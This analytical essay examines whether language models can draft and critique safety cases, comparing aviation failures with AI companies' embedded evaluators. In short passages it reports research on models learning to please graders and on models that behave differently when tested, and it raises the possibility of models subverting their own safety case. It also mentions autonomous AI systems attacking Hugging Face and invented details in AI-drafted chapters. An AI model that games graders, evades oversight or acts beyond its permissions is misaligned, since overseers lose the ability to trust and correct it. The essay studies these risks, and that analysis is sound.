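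Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the full GPT-4o chapter. The chapter included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. It also mentioned a power of 600 megawatts, although the building can host at most 20 megawatts. Some passages described what a section ought to contain, and others were leftover conversation between the AI agents that produced the text.

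The passage on boric acid is compliance-driven, because it would read the same for a different reactor. When the team let the tool retrieve less relevant source passages, its drafts contained more of this plausible but generic material, such as text about secondary control centres.

In another variation, a draft contained a note that some dimensions still had to come from a named engineering report. The evaluators counted such placeholders as a loss of quality. A reviewer can act more easily on a note that says what is missing than on a generic sentence that sounds certain, although placeholders don't belong in a finished chapter and the tool should perhaps have found the dimensions itself.

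Some of these faults came from the software around the model. The tool could not read tables or diagrams in its sources, and its feature for checking a whole document was not working.

The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would cut the time to write the safety analysis by about half, but nobody timed the work, and there was no human-written chapter in the same format to compare the draft with. The saving also depends on how hard the errors are to find. To catch the wrong leak limit, somebody had to look up the figure in the design document, which a human writer would have done anyway.

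### Seventy cases for one product

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, tested drafting on a real product, a wildfire monitor that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They generated assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, to argue that the monitor met the law's cybersecurity requirements. Qwen3-Coder, a model small enough to run on the team's own computers, wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements.

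The cases contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 (86%) had a reference to a source. These references came from just 42 source entries. The researchers point out that the 86% figure measures traceability and does not show that the evidence is correct.

The researchers suggest that the 49 pieces of evidence without a reference could help the manufacturer find gaps in its documentation. But a missing reference could also mean that the model made the evidence up. The researchers also acknowledge that better writing cannot get a product to a higher security level, because the manufacturer has to change its practices.

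### Why resemblance is weak evidence

If researchers used the Nimrod safety case as the model answer in a drafting test, an exact copy would score 100%, even though it would include a fire suppression system that did not exist and the "Tolerable" grade for Hazard H73. A better safety case, which left the hazard open and reported the fuel leaks accurately, would lose marks for each difference.

Most published examples are probably less flawed than that, but Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three of them. A model that closely reproduces a human argument may therefore reproduce its mistakes. Even when the example is sound, its reasoning applies to one system in one setting. If the argument is copied for another aircraft, the evidence may not support the same wording.

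### NASA's review of the field

Graydon and Lehman, who study safety-critical avionics at NASA, looked for scientific support for using language models in safety cases. They found 14 works, more than half of them workshop papers or preprints. Seven proposed using the models to generate arguments, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate parts of arguments into a formal language for further analysis. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight described a study of how well the method worked.

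Four studies tested models on diagram notation, with questions such as whether a parent element can have several children. The answers are in online manuals, and a person can know the notation perfectly without being able to judge whether an aircraft is safe.

Six studies tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have repeated what it had already seen. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Other studies compared models or ways of instructing them, but such comparisons can identify the best option tested without showing that it is good enough.

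Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was "no evidence" of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

Parts of their case are out of date. As evidence that models are unreliable, they cited a Google summary that confused programmable electronic systems with personal protective equipment. The Idaho comparison suggests that a strong model with the right documents makes far fewer such errors. They also argued that models replicate patterns from their training data without regard for truth. That claim is hard to defend for the models of late 2026, which can do original technical work.

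Guerra and Khlaaf also rely partly on old evidence. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model correctly answered fewer than half of the factual questions. That test measured what the models could recall, but a drafting tool can look up the facts.

A better model does not fix a badly designed test, however, and several of the NASA objections are about people. Graydon and Lehman wanted experiments on how well people supervise a model's draft, which is a different job from writing one. They doubted that drafting tools would save much effort, because the thinking takes more effort than the typing. They also wanted researchers to compare the tools with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

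Guerra and Khlaaf's strongest objection also applies regardless of the model. They argue that licensing documents are a way to make sure the people responsible for a nuclear plant understand and control its risks. A draft could be accurate in every detail and still not achieve this if nobody at the company had thought it through.

The 2026 drafting experiments have not filled the main gap that the NASA review identified. The Idaho team tested an introductory chapter, the Department of Energy converted an existing analysis, and the wildfire study treated each legal requirement separately. Current models may well be able to write a complete and sound safety argument, but none of these experiments tested whether they can.

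### Models as critics

Language models may be more useful for finding flaws in a safety case than for writing one. Human authors tend to overlook evidence against their own conclusions, and a model can quickly suggest defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) that they have missed. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reported on 171 defeaters that a model generated for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. About half gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were too flawed to fix.

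Eight practitioners then used the method while working on safety cases and included about 32% of the model's defeaters. People and the model each found some defeaters that the other had missed. The 32% figure shows that the engineers thought many of the suggestions were worth including, but not how many pointed to real dangers. Graydon and Lehman noticed that some published defeaters were ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a normal safety analysis should already cover.

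Viger argues that a false defeater is a fairly safe error because it creates unnecessary doubt, whereas a false argument creates unjustified confidence. This is broadly right about a single defeater. But if a safety case lists dozens of minor doubts and answers them all, readers may think it was tested more thoroughly than it was.

People also find it hard to agree on which defeaters are good. Rohlinger and colleagues studied two reviewers' ratings of the defeaters from the cruise-control and CERN cases. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure that equals 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. When the reviewers rated the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%. Both gave most of them the top mark, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. The kappa was therefore

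(0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

The highest of the study's six kappa values was 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate the defeaters. It scored an average of 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But they trained it on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on, which were probably the easier ones. Software can rate more consistently than people without being better at recognising a serious danger.

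In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review GSN arguments using rules based on established review criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found some real problems, but their reviews sometimes contained invented details or comments too generic to help. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

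All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The scoring would still be limited, because Yu and colleagues rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all three while missing the most dangerous fault. A harder test would be to plant known faults in a sound safety case, then count how many a model finds and how many sound steps it wrongly criticises.

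The wildfire study shows how hard it can be to check one automated judge with another. Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether evidence supported a claim. In its best configuration, it correctly classified about 88% of 24 test pairs based on an independent auditor's records. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

The product's owner then reviewed a sample of decisions by this program and a second one, and rated the first program's explanations clearly higher. A language model that reviewed the same sample rated the two programs' explanations about equally. In one configuration, the owner marked half of the first program's decisions as correct, while the language model marked 11% as correct.

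The product's owner co-authored the study, so the researchers included the language model partly as a check on the owner's bias. When the owner and the model disagreed, the researchers concluded that the model was wrong. This is plausible, since the owner knew the product far better, but the model is of little use as a check if the researchers trust the owner whenever the two disagree.

### Pleasing a grader and persuading a reader

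Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether this can teach a model to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose what the grader wanted.

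A model with this tendency might draft a compliance-driven safety case, written to suit the people who decide whether to accept it. However, the experiment did not involve safety cases, and a single run without safety training cannot show how often a released model would behave this way. The risk would probably be greatest if a company trained a model to imitate approved documents. The Nimrod safety case would have counted as a good example to imitate until a Nimrod crashed in September 2006.

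Such a model would be more dangerous if its writing were also persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), the safety-case specialist Bloomfield asked an audience of certification experts a related question: "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?"

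Hackenburg and colleagues did not test safety cases either. An engineer reviewing a safety case has some protection against persuasive writing that a potential donor lacks, because she can compare the draft's leak limit with the one in the design document. Persuasive writing is more likely to affect judgements she cannot look up, such as whether pilots will recognise a fault within four seconds.

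## What the cases suggest about safety cases drafted by AI at scale

AI drafting could help most with unfinished and outdated documents, such as the Nimrod analysis, which nobody finished, and the 737 MAX documents, which Boeing let go out of date. It would do less about false assumptions like the one in the 787's battery assessment. Officials accepted known dangers in the Taipan and the Osprey, and AI drafting could make a bad decision of that kind easier to defend.

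### Finishing neglected analysis

BAE handed over the Nimrod safety case with 40% of the hazards open. A current AI model could draft an entry for each of them in a day. It could also correct two of the case's worst errors, the leak rate and the omission of the blow-off valve, by searching the maintenance records and incident reports. But somebody had to look at an aircraft to find the gaps in the insulation.

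The same tool could also have filled in every entry without anyone examining the hazards. Fire suppression is a standard subject in safety cases, so a model with little source material could write a convincing paragraph about it for a bay that had no fire suppression. BAE's "Open" label at least showed readers that the question was unsettled, but a tool that treats every blank as a defect would replace the label with prose.

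Engineers also learn by writing safety cases. Graydon and Lehman warned that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. The consultants who treated safety cases as secretarial work did little of this thinking, so they would lose little by using a model. A team that uses the writing to question its own design has more to lose, and the loss might not be visible in the finished document.

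### Keeping documents up to date

After redesigning MCAS in March 2016, Boeing updated its internal requirement sheets but not the certification plans. A model with access to both could have detected that only the sheets described low-speed operation, and it could have repeated the comparison after every change. One of the rules Moghaddam proposes for AI drafts is that the argument must show conflicts between claims openly.

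However, a safety document can be updated without anyone correctly reassessing the danger. Boeing did reassess the more powerful MCAS, but wrongly kept the "major" rating. An automatic update would have copied that rating into every document, and the FAA would have received consistent documents that all contained the same mistake.

Tidying a document can also remove evidence. The best clue to the wiring problem in Swissair's entertainment system was a contradiction in an early draft, and that contradiction was missing from the approved version. A drafting tool should therefore report a contradiction to an engineer before removing it.

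### Assumptions nobody questioned

An engineer could have exposed the unstated assumption about the 787's battery with little effort by asking a model to list everything that had to be true for a failure to stay within one cell. Only more tests on hot and electrically grounded batteries could have shown that the assumption was false. A model that relies on published guidance can also miss an unsupported figure. Boeing's four-second reaction time came from FAA guidance that no studies supported, so a model that checked the figure against the guidance would have confirmed it.

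If one model both writes and reviews safety cases, its blind spots become a common cause of failure in both steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model overlooks a critical assumption in 100 of every 1,000 cases it drafts. A reviewer that misses one in ten of those mistakes, and whose errors are unrelated to the drafter's, would let through 10 of the bad cases, while a reviewer that misses everything the drafter missed would let through all 100.

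### Justifying a decision already made

The officials who approved the Taipan's helmet display knew what the test pilots had found, so a better-written report would probably have changed little. A model could have helped by drafting the missing risk analysis, but it could just as easily have written a justification for the decision the Army had already made. Investigators learned something from the absence of a documented analysis. If an official can produce one with a model in an afternoon, its presence no longer shows that anybody analysed the risk.

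Getting another opinion also becomes quick when the evaluator is a model, so an organisation that wants a pass could make ten attempts in a morning. If each attempt had a 30% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe display, as in the Taipan example, the chance of at least one pass would be 97%. Repeated answers from one model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a reviewer should still ask to see the discarded attempts.

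AI drafting gives reviewers a new way to spot a document written to win approval, because they can change the source documents and generate the draft again. A reviewer could, for example, remove every mention of the fire extinguisher. If the new draft still relies on an extinguisher, the original wording was not based on the evidence. A draft that passes this test follows its sources, but the sources may still describe the aircraft wrongly.

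### If drafts are tuned to reviewers

An invented example shows how drafts can get better at winning acceptance without the systems they describe becoming safer. A regulator receives 1,000 safety cases, of which 800 are sound. Its reviewers accept 95% of the sound cases and 30% of the unsound ones. Companies then start drafting with a model tuned to what reviewers like, and the reviewers accept 80% of the unsound cases.

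| | Ordinary drafts | Tuned drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cases accepted | 760 | 760 |
| Unsound cases accepted | 60 | 160 |
| Share of accepted cases that are sound | 93% | 83% |

If the regulator had accepted every case without reading it, 80% of the accepted cases would have been sound, so reviewing the tuned drafts adds very little. But the overall acceptance rate rises from 82% to 92%, which both the companies and the regulator could easily mistake for an improvement in quality.

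AI drafting might also raise the share of sound cases, for instance by finding contradictions early. For accepted cases to be as reliable as before, that share would have to rise from 80% to about 91%, which means cutting the share of unsound cases by more than half.

A company could end up with tuned drafts without intending to, because keeping the templates that reviewers accepted quickly and dropping the ones that drew questions selects for acceptance. The jump from 30% to 80% is an assumption, but researchers could measure the real effect by planting faults in sound cases and having reviewers read ordinary and tuned versions.

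### Ten times as many documents

Volume is a problem even if the drafts are no more persuasive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of reviewers has 8,000 hours a year. It can spend 80 hours on each safety case if companies submit 100, but only eight if they submit 1,000.

Each case contains 400 factual statements, of which four are false, and checking one statement against the equipment takes an hour. A reviewer who picks statements at random has a 59% chance of finding at least one false statement in 80 hours, and an 8% chance in eight hours.

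Good reviewers would do better than this because they would start with the catastrophic hazards. A model could also compare all 400 statements with the project's records in minutes and leave people to check whatever requires a visit. Many of the 1,000 cases would share passages, which reviewers could check once. But if they missed a false statement in a shared passage, that statement would appear in hundreds of approved documents.

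Even without AI-drafted documents, the FAA sometimes delegated more work because it could not keep up with its reviews. A regulator that receives many AI drafts could instead set how many hours of review each kind of case needs and accept only as many cases as it has time to review. Companies would then lose much of the time they had saved by drafting faster.

### Boeing's delegates and the evaluators inside AI companies

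In late 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Like Boeing's delegates, these evaluators judge a company's work from the inside, though they assess its models and safety work in general, not AI-drafted safety cases in particular.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

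OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months.

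| | Boeing's delegates | Evaluators at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Boeing | Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| What they see | Design documents, test reports and the colleagues who wrote them | METR can use internal tools | Agreed models and records, including safety case documents for Transluce |
| What they can do | Make or refuse findings that the FAA relies on | METR can publish its assessments | Publish their assessments |
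| Who can redact or delay | Findings go to the FAA, which can ask for the evidence | Anthropic can require redactions within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Some of the evaluators are clearly more independent than Boeing's delegates in how they are paid. Accenture's position is more awkward because it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. It has set a target of 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators.

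OpenAI's arrangement with evaluators is narrower than it sounded in September, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

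The MAX investigation shows why this could matter. Boeing's engineers used an email to record their reasoning about repeated MCAS activation, and internal sheets that the FAA apparently never saw recorded the test pilot's slow response. An outsider with only the formal documents would have missed both. OpenAI replied that its evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

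The greatest difference is authority. A delegate who refuses to make a finding can hold up an aircraft, and the FAA can refuse the certificate. The AI evaluators can criticise a model publicly but cannot stop its release. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR disclosed the ties. The point about authority is hard to answer. The charge that METR is not meaningfully independent is less convincing, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were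 low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had also looked at much more evidence than QinetiQ had when QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod safety case. For an earlier Anthropic report, METR read a draft internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report as a result.

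### Commercial pressure and the companies' safeguards

AI companies are competing with one another, as Boeing was with Airbus when it designed the MAX. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, so the redactions may have been reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

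The wording of the public version can matter too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version the central estimate was just below two, and the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain it was. The papers that Ajax officials gave their minister had a more serious version of this fault.

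Pressure can also shorten the review. METR said in 2025 that it had limited time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising safety. In its account of its external testing, it also said that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release.

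Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted some limits on their control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may disclose when redactions affect its conclusions. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will also send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare these with the public report, which gives OpenAI a reason not to redact too much.

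Redactions do not always matter. Earlier in 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where explicitly noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation authorities can check a document against rules developed over decades. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Companies will find it easier to tune drafts to reviewers' tastes if the reviewers have no agreed standard.

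AI systems also have much shorter service records. By the statistical rule that applied to the Nimrod, six months of use without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of catastrophes is below about six a year. Developers often replace a model before it has accumulated a useful record. But they can repeat a software test thousands of times at little cost, whereas GS Yuasa did its nail test on only one battery. Repeating a test is less useful if the model behaves differently when it detects one, a limitation that Apollo Research lists.

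After an air crash, official investigators can examine the wreckage, demand records and repeat the manufacturer's tests. No investigator has that authority over AI incidents. Transluce investigates them, but in its pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant any access beyond the original agreement.

Most of the people who wrote and approved the aviation documents had careers or licences at stake. Haddon-Cave named individuals at BAE, QinetiQ and the MOD, and Pollard removed the head of the Ajax programme. A model has no licence to lose. Because a manager can't cut its salary either, it might report an unwelcome result that a frightened delegate would withhold. But a manager can change the model's instructions or switch to another model, and people outside the organisation might never find out.

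An AI system could influence its own safety case if a company used it to write about itself or its successor. Aviation offers no precedent for this, because an aircraft cannot influence its safety case. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Until evaluators can rule that out, a company would be wise not to rely on a model's own account of its safety.

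### Practices the cases support

The best-supported practice is to ask the people who use the equipment. Nimrod crews knew that the duct stayed hot, and a pilot with the wiring diagram could have found Swissair's mistake. For an AI system, the equivalent is the people who train the models and work with them every day. Asking them takes time away from their other work. If four people spend a day on each of 1,000 cases, that takes 4,000 working days, or about a year's work for 18 people. A drafting model could reduce that time by turning each statement about daily use into a plain question, such as "Is this duct hot in cruise?"

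A list of unresolved hazards at the front of the document takes almost no effort to produce. With one in BAE's reports, even a hurried reader would have seen that the fire hazard was unresolved. The main drawback is for the seller, because a customer who reads the list may delay the purchase or restrict how people use the equipment. This gives the seller a reason to close entries too early, so the list should also include the entries closed since the last version and the evidence for closing them. Such a list would not have helped with the 787, where nobody had recorded the assumption.

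The 737 MAX is the strongest evidence for reassessing safety after a design change. A model can update the documents with little effort, but pilots still have to test the change in a simulator, so engineers need a rule for which changes require reassessment. They could reopen the assessment whenever a change removes a condition that the old hazard rating relied on. Boeing removed such a condition when it allowed MCAS to activate without a high g-force reading.

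AI systems change throughout training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It therefore argues for evaluators who work inside companies, though Apollo is one of the organisations that would do this work.

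The evidence for naming a human owner is mixed, because Ajax had one throughout. An owner should be responsible for the safety of the people the system could harm, not for delivering it on time, and should be able to explain the argument without reading from the document. If it takes 40 hours to understand a case that well, one person can take on about 40 new cases a year. Moghaddam's design would record who approved each AI-written passage, but not whether they understood it.

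Reviewers also need access to the raw evidence. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A written description would probably not have revealed them. Giving this access takes some of the company's staff time and creates some risk that secrets will leak. Access is of little use if reviewers lack the time or knowledge to use it. The FAA specialists who reviewed Swissair's certification file after the crash had all the documents and still reached the wrong conclusion.
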